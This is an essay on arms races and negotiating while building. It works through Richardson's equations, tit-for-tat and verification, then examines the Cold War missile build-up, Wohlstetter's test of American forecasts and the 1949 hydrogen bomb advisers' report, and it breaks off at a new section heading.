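# Arms races and parallel negotiation, from nuclear missiles to frontier AI

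## What an arms race is and how rivals can negotiate during one

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up faster than normal because of each other. The term goes back to the nineteenth century. After 1918, many people blamed such a race for the First World War, including Lord Grey, who had been Britain's foreign secretary in 1914. The best-known example is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s, analysts have also applied the term to artificial intelligence, at first mostly to military systems and later to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

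Parallel negotiation means seeking an agreement on a technology while continuing to develop or deploy it. The Cold War rivals did this from the late 1950s onward, negotiating over nuclear tests, and later over missiles and warheads, while they kept developing and building weapons.

The most important words in the definition are "because of each other." They express a causal claim, called action-reaction, that one side's build-up causes the other's. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines arms races more narrowly, as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that prompt competitive acquisition of military capability. Companies competing for customers could meet the broader definition but not Smith's.

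Many arms races are lopsided. In a catch-up race, a follower tries to close the gap with a leader. The follower may be building because the leader is ahead, while the leader carries on with plans it would have had anyway. So it helps to ask separately whether each side is reacting to the other.

Rivals can end up racing even if neither wants to attack, because policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so, as Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that buys missiles to deter an attack can also use them to launch one, so its neighbour has to plan for the missiles whatever the buyer intends. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security drive each other into competition.

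### Why two build-ups do not prove a reaction

Suppose two hostile neighbours both double their air forces in ten years. Each may have been responding to the other, but at least three other explanations fit the same figures. Both may have replaced old aircraft on the same schedule because jet engines had become available. Each country's air force and aircraft industry may have lobbied successfully for orders. Or both countries may have been arming against a third.

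Smith calls this an identification problem because quite different models give the same observable predictions. Exponential growth on both sides could come from each side reacting to the other, from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from a common response to a third party. Some scholars doubt the reaction explanation altogether. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, argued from the histories of individual weapons that the action-reaction scheme was "highly dubious, if not completely false", and offered national armaments policy as the explanation instead.

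Analysts can also miss a reaction because the rivals' numbers don't match. A state may react strongly to its rival by building something different, as castle builders and the makers of siege guns did for centuries. A state may also build now because it expects its rival to build later, so its reaction comes before the rival's action. Matching curves are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for action-reaction, and a good case for it needs evidence of what decision-makers knew about the rival, when they learned it, and what they had already planned.

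Occasionally a country has an explicit policy of sizing its forces in response to its rivals' forces. Before the First World War, for example, British policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. In most cases the evidence is less clear, and statistical studies of military spending have found only limited support for stable reactions of this kind.

### Richardson's equations

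Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote action-reaction down as a pair of equations. Let x and y be the armaments of two countries, and let dx/dt and dy/dt be the rates at which they change:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows the buildup and represents what Richardson called fatigue, the cost and weariness of keeping up a large force. The constant g stands for grievance, which pushes armaments up even when the rival has none; a negative g means contentment. The letters l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

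If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, the brakes are stronger than the reactions. Armaments stop changing at x = y = 10, where both right-hand sides equal zero (10 − 20 + 10 = 0). If both countries start with no armaments and the time unit is a year, each reaches about 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three, then slowly approaches 10. If they start at 20, they fall towards 10 instead, so the standoff is expensive but armaments don't grow without limit.

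If k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, with the grievances still at 10, each side starts from nothing and has about 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. Growth in the model has no limit. The equations still have an equilibrium, at −10 for each side, but the two countries move away from it.

A rivalry is stable when ab exceeds kl, that is, when the product of the brakes is greater than the product of the reactions. Grievance affects where a stable rivalry settles, but not whether it is stable. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that two countries with no quarrel can therefore still race. In the runaway example, making both countries contented, with g = h = −10, moves the balance point to +10 each. If both start at 9, they disarm completely in a little over two years, but if both start at 11, they race. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed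 as aggressive intent was defensiveness, a large k or l mistaken for a large g or h.

Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two forces instead of the rival's total. This is closer to a catch-up race, because the follower speeds up and the leader eases off. The model is stable for any positive values of the brakes, and Richardson rejected it as an inadequate description because arms races do occur. That seems hasty, since two countries can still race for a time before their forces level off.

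Richardson tested his main model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had identical coefficients and added their equations, which implies that the combined budget's yearly growth, plotted against its size, should form a straight line. Four points fell very close to such a line, with a slope of about 0.73 a year, and he called the fit marvellously good.

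This fit proves less than it appears to. It rests on only four points, and adding the budgets together hides who was responding to whom. The slope estimates only k − a, and the line reaches zero growth at a combined budget of about £195 million. The combined budget would follow the same line if every government had ignored its rivals and raised its spending at a yearly rate of 0.73 times the amount by which its budget already exceeded some fixed base of its own, provided the four bases added up to £195 million. The equations, which Richardson described with some irony as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", are more useful for asking which quantities matter, namely how strongly each side reacts and what holds it back.

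### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The other standard model assumes that they do think, or at least that their choices have consequences they can learn from. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In an arms race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means building. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs, with the first player's points listed first:

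| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Build** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Since building is better either way, both players build, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. The definition also requires that 3 exceed the average of 5 and 0, so that the players cannot do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

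Players have no reason to cooperate if they play the game only once, and playing a known number of rounds doesn't change this. They have no reason to cooperate in the final round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Cooperation becomes possible when the players expect to keep meeting and don't know which meeting will be the last. Axelrod represents this with a discount factor, w, which is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It is below 1 because people care less about later payoffs and because the relationship might end.

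Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move. A rival that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player gets 3 every round, for a total of 3/(1 − w). A rival that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). The two totals are equal at w = 0.5, and above that the rival gets more by always cooperating than by always defecting.

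A rival might instead alternate between defecting and cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on, for a total value of 5/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation earns more once w exceeds 2/3, so the future has to matter somewhat more to deter a rival from alternating than from defecting every round.

Both thresholds hold only if a breach is visible at once. In practice, it takes time to discover a rival's breach or advance, and this delay is called the detection lag. If retaliation starts only after two rounds, a permanent defector collects 5 twice before dropping to 1, and cooperation requires w² ≥ 0.5, or w of at least about 0.71. For a rival who adapts the alternating trick to the delay, defecting for two rounds and then cooperating for two, the threshold rises to about 0.82. With a lag of five rounds, even the threshold for a permanent defector is 0.87. Axelrod concluded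 that arms control agreements can be stable only if the parties can detect violations before the violations add up to more than retaliation can undo. This is the case for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement.

Cooperation depends on payoffs as well as patience. Jervis argued that it is more likely when each side gains little from exploiting the other and loses little from being exploited. If the payoff for building unilaterally drops from 5 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, both thresholds fall to 1/3. Inspections that speed up detection and defences that make a surprise build-up less useful are therefore substitutes in making cooperation easier to sustain.

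Rivals can also stop expecting a shared future. Axelrod warned against trying to bankrupt a rival power, because a government that expects to be finished soon has little reason to protect the relationship and may strike while it can. His example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor after American sanctions. The same reasoning applies to any race that one side expects to win outright.

### What Axelrod's tournaments found

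The thresholds show that tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation, but not that it is a good strategy against unknown opponents. Axelrod tested that by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs. Fourteen entries, plus a program that chose at random, played each other and their own copies in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points a game (unbroken cooperation would have earned 600). The top eight programs were the only ones that never defected first, at least until the last few rounds. The lowest scorer among them averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

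Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again, even though the other entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

These results are easy to overstate because the winner of a round robin depends on which strategies are entered. Axelrod found at least three rules that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had mailed to contestants, which retaliated only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat also never outscores its opponent in a match. It does well by getting good results for both players, which makes it hard to recommend to a government that measures success by its lead over a rival.

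Tit-for-tat's other weakness is that a single defection can set off a long run of retaliation, as happened in one recorded game against a program called JOSS. JOSS played tit-for-tat but made an unprovoked defection about a tenth of the time. It first did so in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated in round 8, and the two continued to alternate. A second unprovoked defection in round 25 started another series in the rounds when each had still been cooperating, so from then on both defected in every round. They finished with 236 and 241 points.

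Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it retaliates, its rival retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next misreading may restore cooperation or may lead to mutual defection at 1 point each, which lasts until another error. If players are as likely to misread defection as cooperation, then over a long enough game they cooperate only half the time and average 2.25 points, however rare the errors are, because rarer errors lengthen the good and bad spells alike.

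When Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading each move, tit-for-tat still came first, mainly because most of the other programs were even less forgiving. But he thought that in many circumstances a response should be slightly smaller than the provocation, and cited a proposal that NATO move one American division to Europe for every three Soviet divisions mobilised. Wu and Axelrod (1995) later examined two changes to tit-for-tat for games in which players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. The generous version leaves some defections unpunished, and the contrite version accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. However, a state can be contrite only if it knows it has made a mistake, and it does not know when a rival has misread its harmless test as a breach. Generosity therefore looks more useful for intelligence errors, although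 it lets a real cheat get away with more.

### Three ways to negotiate while building

In the basic game, what the players say doesn't matter unless they act on it. Negotiators can change the game by agreeing on what counts as a breach, arranging for inspectors to find one sooner, or trading away the weapons that make a breach tempting. Their options depend a good deal on what their own side is building at the time.

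A bargaining chip is a programme continued or started partly so that it can be traded away in talks. A deal is possible if each side would rather eliminate the other's weapon than keep its own. But if the rival believes that the owner would cancel the programme anyway, it can wait and offer nothing in return. To make the chip credible, the owner has to fund the programme as though it meant to deploy the weapon, which creates contractors, officers and legislators who do want it deployed. Meanwhile, the rival may start a bargaining chip of its own. In the end, neither side may be willing to give up its programme.

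In a two-track approach, one side publicly commits to deploy by a set date unless talks succeed first. NATO's decision of December 1979 on missiles in Europe is the standard example. A commitment with a deadline is less vague than an ordinary bargaining chip, because the rival knows what will happen and when. But the rival also knows how long it has to persuade voters in the deploying countries to stop the deployment, which might be easier than making concessions. If the date arrives with no agreement, the side that set it must either deploy or lose credibility in the next round of talks.

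Reciprocal restraint means holding back without a treaty, expecting the rival to do the same. It is tit-for-tat's opening move. Axelrod thought that arms control between the superpowers could evolve tacitly like this, since each knew it would be dealing with the other for a very long time. He pointed to soldiers on the Western Front who had refrained from shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did too. In his game, a player loses little by trying. Against a rival that never cooperates, tit-for-tat gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and loses nothing after that. In a real arms race, a side could lose far more if one round of restraint lets the rival gain a lasting lead. Without a written agreement on what the restraint covers, each side may also think that it has kept the bargain and the other has broken it.

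Outsiders can find it hard to tell the three apart, because officials have a strong incentive to describe a weapon they want as a bargaining chip, and to describe giving up a weapon they no longer want as a gesture of restraint. Their actions after the rival made an offer, or failed to make one, are usually better evidence than their statements.

The Cold War record and the competition in AI raise the same two questions. The first is whether one side's advance changed what its rival built. Evidence that it did would be a decision the rival made after the advance, or after a forecast of it, that differed from what the rival had already planned. The second is what talks achieved while both sides kept building. A signed limit is weak evidence of an achievement if it sits above what either side intended to build. A cancelled programme, a smaller force than planned or an inspection that would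 not otherwise have taken place is stronger evidence.

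## The missile build-up, 1957 to 1972: did each side respond to the other?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to North America, so American intelligence agencies began forecasting how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would build. Their early forecasts were far too high, and people have argued ever since about how much of the American missile force was a response to Soviet missiles that did not exist.

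### The missile gap

The journalist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", described the forecasts in a comment printed with Albert Wohlstetter's essay *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). According to Alsop, the agencies first estimated that the Soviet Union could produce about 150 ICBMs by 1961. At the time, American strategic forces presented only about 50 targets and had no system to warn of a missile attack, so 150 missiles might have been enough to destroy them on the ground.

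From 1958 the agencies gradually switched to asking what the Soviet leaders intended to produce, and more of their analysts came to doubt that there would be a gap. In an early-1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts judged that Soviet missile development was orderly and not a "crash" effort. They also admitted that they lacked important information about production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Alsop estimated that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960. John F. Kennedy won the presidency the next month after warning voters about the gap.

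In August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite returned photographs for the first time, and over the following year satellite photographs showed that the gap was in America's favour. According to the magazine The American Prospect, a 1961 intelligence estimate listed only four Soviet ICBMs, all at a test site called Plesetsk. Even several times that number would have been far below 150. That autumn Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead.

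By then the United States had ordered a large force of its own. General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, wrote in a *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* dated 13 November 1961 that the Air Force already had 600 Minuteman ICBMs on order. The Air Force wanted 600 more in the next budget, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted 100 more. McNamara thought most of the force the country would need before 1967 was already on order. Nevertheless, by September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, as McNamara reported in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

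The missile gap can explain only part of the American build-up. The government may have placed some of the first 600 orders because of the high forecasts, although Alsop complained that President Eisenhower's budget ceilings had prevented much of a response. But it ordered the other 400 after its own officials had announced that the United States was ahead.

Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, also pointed out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the first half of his study, that the agencies had overestimated Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe. By 1963 the two errors were about the same size. He added that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had tried hard to convince the world that the Soviet ICBM programme was large. If Khrushchev's boasts led the United States to order extra missiles,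 they left the Soviet Union further behind than if he had told the truth.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet force grew slowly at first. American analysts estimated that it had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in service on 1 October 1963, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian. They attributed a pause in construction in 1962 mainly to technical trouble with two new missiles. Construction then sped up. The 1961 figure below comes from The American Prospect, those for 1964 to 1967 from Wohlstetter, and the last from the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972).

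| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers in service |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 4 |
| October 1963 | 105–120 |
| 1964–65 | about 200 |
| October 1966 | 340 |
| October 1967 | 720 |
| May 1972 | 1,527 |

The Soviet Union had another 91 launchers under construction in May 1972. The American force had almost stopped growing by 1967, and in 1972 it had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the same 656 submarine launchers. The Soviet Union therefore passed the United States in ICBMs between 1967 and 1972. It was still behind at sea, with 516 launchers in October 1972, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

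This looks like a catch-up race in which the Soviet Union reacted to the United States, which mostly didn't react in turn. The dates are consistent with that, because the analysts who reported the pause of 1962 also thought that Soviet planners had made important new decisions about the ICBM programme that year. By then the planners knew that the United States was building hundreds of Minuteman missiles and had seen through Khrushchev's boasts. But the figures would have been much the same if the Soviet Union had simply wanted a large force and had to wait for a missile good enough to build in quantity.

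### McNamara in 1962 and 1967

McNamara gave the classic statement of the action-reaction claim in his 1967 speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco. He argued that, whatever either side's intentions, its actions in building up nuclear forces, "or even realistically potential actions", "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Because the claim includes potential actions, it can cover reactions to forecasts, such as the missile gap. It is also a very strong claim, because "necessarily" means that a single build-up the other side ignored would refute it.

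In the same passage McNamara blamed a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons development. Once a weapon works, he said, there is pressure from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence requires. This explanation differs from action-reaction because the pressure he described comes from inside a country and would exist even if the rival built nothing.

His own advice to Kennedy five years earlier illustrates that pressure. On 5 December 1962, more than a year after the missile gap had disappeared, McNamara told the president that estimates of how many strategic weapons the country needed were uncertain, and recommended that they "take that requirement and double it and buy it." Kennedy thought the United States already had enough to deter a Soviet attack. *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, a National Security Archive transcript from the same day, records him saying, "I don't see quite why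 we're building as many as we're building."

Whether doubling the requirement counts as a reaction to the Soviet Union depends on how planners calculate the requirement. The 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force that could strike back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Such a requirement grows with the Soviet force, and doubling it also doubles the American response to each new Soviet base. By 1967 McNamara was basing the requirement on damage to Soviet society instead. He calculated that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its population and half its industry, and American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. New Soviet missiles didn't change the number of cities to destroy, so the United States had little reason to react to them as long as enough of its own weapons could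 survive an attack and reach their targets. This is consistent with the fact that it bought no more launchers.

### Wohlstetter's test of the forecasts

Many critics of American policy in the early 1970s argued more specifically that American planners overestimated future Soviet forces, added a margin for safety and built too much, so the Soviet Union had to respond. Wohlstetter attacked this theory in his two essays, starting with the part he could check.

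Wohlstetter went through the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected the long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers whose target dates had passed by mid-1972. There were 51: 11 for ICBMs, 15 for submarine-launched missiles, 14 for heavy bombers and 11 for medium bombers. Most gave a low and a high figure. He left out short-term predictions that amounted to counting launchers already under construction. He preferred the secretary's statements to the intelligence estimates because they were precise and because the secretary used them to justify his programmes.

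The Soviet Union deployed more than the midpoint of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases, and more than the high end in 42. It never deployed less than the low end. The earliest prediction Wohlstetter plotted was one of the more accurate. In February 1962, the secretary expected the Soviet Union to have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967, and it had 570.

On average, the middle of the predicted range was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine-launched missiles. The predictions were less accurate for the increase alone, because the totals include launchers that could already be counted. If the Soviet Union had 700 missiles, the secretary predicted 900 and the actual number turned out to be 1,300, he would have predicted 69 per cent of the total but only a third of the increase. In Wohlstetter's data, the predicted increase for ICBMs also averaged a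 third of the actual increase.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that intelligence estimates in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM deployment by about as many launchers as earlier ones had overestimated it. It blames the underestimates on analysts' failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

This is strong evidence against constant overestimation, but not as strong as 49 out of 51 suggests. The secretary made several overlapping predictions each year about the same few Soviet programmes, so one repeated mistake could account for most of the errors. McNamara said in 1965 that he saw no sign of the Soviet Union seeking a force as large as America's, and someone who believed that would keep guessing low. Nearly half of the predictions were about bombers, where the usual mistake was to expect the Soviet Union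 to retire old aircraft that it kept. The first predictions Wohlstetter studied also date only from 1962, when the United States had already ordered 600 Minuteman missiles. If overestimates did drive American orders, they would have done so mainly before then.

The test also doesn't show whether the Soviet Union was responding to the United States, because it compares American predictions with Soviet deployments without considering the reasons for them. The CIA historians' explanation for the low estimates suggests that it was responding, at least in part. Forecasters can easily underestimate a rival that is determined to catch up if they assume it will be content with less.

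### When a threat discourages a response

Besides the predictions, Wohlstetter had another objection to the action-reaction theory. A government that overestimates its rival need not build more, because a large enough threat can make a response look futile. His main example was McNamara's decision not to build a full missile defence of American cities, because McNamara thought the Soviet Union had, or could build, too many missiles for it to work. Underestimating a rival can also lead a government to spend more. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defences after studies had assumed that it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s. With a better forecast, it might have spent less.

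Richardson's equations don't allow for this, because in them a larger rival force always pushes a country to build faster. McNamara's "necessarily" doesn't either. Counting any change of plan as a reaction, even a cut, would save the claim, but Wohlstetter was right that this version, which he called a "portentous tautology", no longer predicts anything.

Wohlstetter also thought it absurd to call the build-up a race when the two sides were moving in opposite directions. Corrected for inflation, American spending on strategic forces peaked at more than $19 billion in the years from 1956 to 1961 and fell to $6.77 billion in 1974. The combined explosive power of American weapons had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet strategic spending, meanwhile, rose steadily, roughly in line with the country's economy.

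That is a fair description of the late 1960s but not of the whole period. Spending on a weapon falls once a country has finished buying it, and by the middle of the decade the United States had paid for most of its missiles while scrapping nearly 1,500 expensive medium bombers. Explosive power fell partly because more accurate missiles could do the same job with smaller warheads, but the number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972. The United States built quickly and then stopped adding launchers, and the Soviet Union built quickly a few years later. The Soviet build-up may have been a late response to the American one.

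### What his critics replied

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared beside Wohlstetter's second essay, accused him of attacking a claim that no serious analyst had made, that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. In their view, the United States was usually slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume that the Soviets would mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production went on. Wohlstetter's figures covered only the last of these mistakes.

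Their better argument was that counting missiles ignores what the missiles can do. Over the same years, American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and to carry several separately aimed warheads sooner than they did. They also expected Chinese ICBMs too early. In 1967 McNamara thought China might test a long-range missile or launch a satellite by the end of the year, but Halperin and Stone dated the first Chinese missile test to 1973. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was more sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled forecasts that the Soviet Union would have several thousand missile-defence interceptors, when it had built fewer than 100. Each of these overestimates helped to justify an American programme. The underestimates in Wohlstetter's data were not linked to any such programme, since the United States was not adding launchers anyway.

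Halperin and Stone also noted that officials can make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release, regardless of what is in the classified estimates. They suspected that the launcher predictions had been declassified selectively, because the sections on other Soviet and Chinese weapons remained secret.

Even with these replies, the theory of constant overestimation fails. But the replies show that American forecasts could be too low for one weapon and too high for another in the same year, and that the overestimates may have had more influence on what the United States built.

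### Why the spending figures don't settle it

In principle, the two countries' budgets could show whether they reacted to each other, without the need to settle the arguments about forecasts. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute found "only a vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet defence spending. Some new spending by one side produced no reaction from the other, and some produced an irrelevant one. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne quote him in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021).

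A weak correlation is hard to interpret, though. The years from 1957 to 1972 provide only sixteen annual observations, and each of Richardson's equations has three coefficients to estimate, even before allowing for delays. The delays were long because a Soviet ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to build and a submarine launcher about two and a half, on top of the time needed to notice a rival's programme and plan a response. A country can also respond by moving money from one weapon to another, which leaves its total spending unchanged. American totals also include the cost of the Vietnam War, which had little to do with Soviet missiles.

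American strategic spending fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1961 to 1974 while Soviet spending rose, so an equation fitted to those years could easily imply that the Soviet build-up led the United States to spend less. More likely, American spending fell because the United States had finished its purchases. Soviet spending that rose with the economy would be consistent with a government following its own plan, but also with one steadily making up a large deficit in missiles.

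The Soviet figures are also not independent of the American ones. Norris and Cochran point out in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) that the Soviet government released almost no information about its forces, and that American agencies' estimates of them often reflected different biases. If those agencies tended to raise their estimates when the Pentagon was asking for more money, a statistician would find a correlation that looked like the two sides reacting to each other but came entirely from decisions in Washington. The same problem affects Wohlstetter's test a little, since his "actual" Soviet numbers are later American estimates, but analysts could count missile silos from satellite images much more accurately than they could estimate the Soviet defence budget.

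### Budgets, generals and Kremlin politics

Perhaps the causes were mostly domestic, since neither forecasts nor budgets show a simple reaction. There is good evidence for this in Washington. In 1961 the Air Force requested 600 extra Minuteman missiles, six times as many as McNamara did, although both had access to the same satellite photographs. In a footnote to a 1960 intelligence estimate, which the CIA has since published, the Air Force's intelligence chief wrote that Soviet rulers definitely intended to achieve clear military superiority. His colleagues in the other agencies had not concluded this. Les Aspin, a congressman, even said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was never with the Soviet Union but between the Army and the Navy.

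Soviet politics mattered at least as much. Khrushchev built up nuclear forces while cutting the army, and kept total defence spending fairly stable. Alsop thought the older services had resisted the new missiles to protect their share of the budget, which would help explain why there were so few in 1961. After Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, the new leadership under Leonid Brezhnev expanded both the nuclear forces and the army. The rapid growth in ICBMs after 1965 coincides with that change at least as closely as with anything the United States did.

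Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucratic politics mattered but denied that it explained an arms race. Military services ask for more money, but other parts of the government compete for it, and some officials have the job of cutting budgets. He listed weapons that the United States had cancelled after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft after ten years of work. If rivalry between the services were enough to produce constant growth, American strategic spending would not have fallen by almost two-thirds.

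Domestic explanations account better for the size and timing of each build-up than for why both countries wanted long-range missiles in the first place, or why an Air Force request succeeded when it did. A general asking for missiles needs to cite an enemy, and his case is easier to win when that enemy is better armed. Some of what looks like domestic politics is therefore how a country reacts to its rival.

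### "When we cut, they build"

In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, gave Congress the best-known summary of the case against action-reaction. He testified that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg and colleagues, who write for a think tank that favours modernising American nuclear forces, found almost no evidence that other countries had matched American restraint, and report that many of the former officials they interviewed cited Brown's remark. But they argue mainly against the idea that the United States led the race. They accept that the two sides' programmes interacted, and argue that American moves often followed Soviet ones, which is still action-reaction, with the Soviet Union moving first.

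Brown's remark is accurate about the launchers, but people who quote it tend to overestimate what it proves. A country trying to close a gap responds to the size of its rival's force, not to whether the rival is still adding to it. When the United States stopped at about 1,000 ICBMs, the Soviet Union had fewer, and it would have kept building whether it was reacting to the American force or ignoring it.

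The better test is what the Soviet Union did after drawing level in ICBMs. It kept building them, and by 1972 it had almost 50% more than the United States. That seems to support Brown, but Soviet planners may have been comparing total forces, and the United States was well ahead in bombers and submarine missiles. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 submarine launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers, a total of 2,238. The American forces that McNamara listed in 1967 add up to about 2,256. The match is partly luck, since the CIA thought that 120 of the Soviet ICBMs might be meant for targets in Europe, and the Soviet Union had more launchers on the way. Still, a government trying to equal the American total would have ended up with about this many.

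The National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that neither superpower was willing to be in an inferior position and that both sought an advantage. Governments with those aims would react to falling behind and keep building when ahead, so Brown and McNamara could both have been partly right.

The American pause was also restraint only in a loose sense. The United States stopped adding launchers because McNamara thought it had enough, and it was preparing to put several warheads on each missile. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on both sides' strategic missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union turned it down. But a freeze then would have locked in a large American lead, so a Soviet government trying to catch up had as much reason to refuse as one ignoring the United States.

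## Restraint offered first: the hydrogen bomb, nuclear tests and the 1991 cuts

Johnson's freeze would have taken effect only once both sides had agreed to it. A country can also hold back first and invite its rival to do the same. American scientists proposed this in 1949 for the hydrogen bomb, which did not yet exist, and each superpower later tried it at least once. Some of these offers led to large cuts, but after one of them the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work on the weapons that the United States had given up.

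### The advisers' report of 1949

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended an American monopoly that many people in the West had counted on to offset larger Soviet armies. A group of scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding more fuel, which is cheap.

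The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort, although they gave a concerted one a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their main objection was that a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones would kill enormous numbers of civilians wherever anyone used it.

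The committee's members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the United States could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The whole committee agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, so even a pledge that covered only tests would have done much to prevent the weapon.

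The Fermi and Rabi proposal is close to tit-for-tat, with a detected test triggering retaliation. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi had reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the Super if the Soviet Union did. The majority's proposal is harder to describe as tit-for-tat because it had no trigger.

Both proposals called for restraint only on the Super. In the same report, the advisers asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield weapons. They also supported the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. This other work made giving up the Super safer for the United States, but a Soviet planner would have seen a rival renouncing one weapon while expanding the rest.

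President Harry Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The country was reacting to a Soviet fission bomb and to a guess by the Super's supporters that the Soviet Union might already be in the lead. The historian David Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the United States had no information about Soviet work on hydrogen bombs until August 1953.

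Still, the United States did react to the Soviet explosion. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), distinguished two fusion experiments that the United States carried out in the Pacific in the spring of 1951. Planners had scheduled Item, a test of the booster, before the Soviet explosion, but they added George because of it. While finishing the calculations for George, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of the design that made very large hydrogen bombs possible, in which a fission bomb at one end of a casing compresses a separate fusion stage before igniting it.

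### A proposal to postpone the first test

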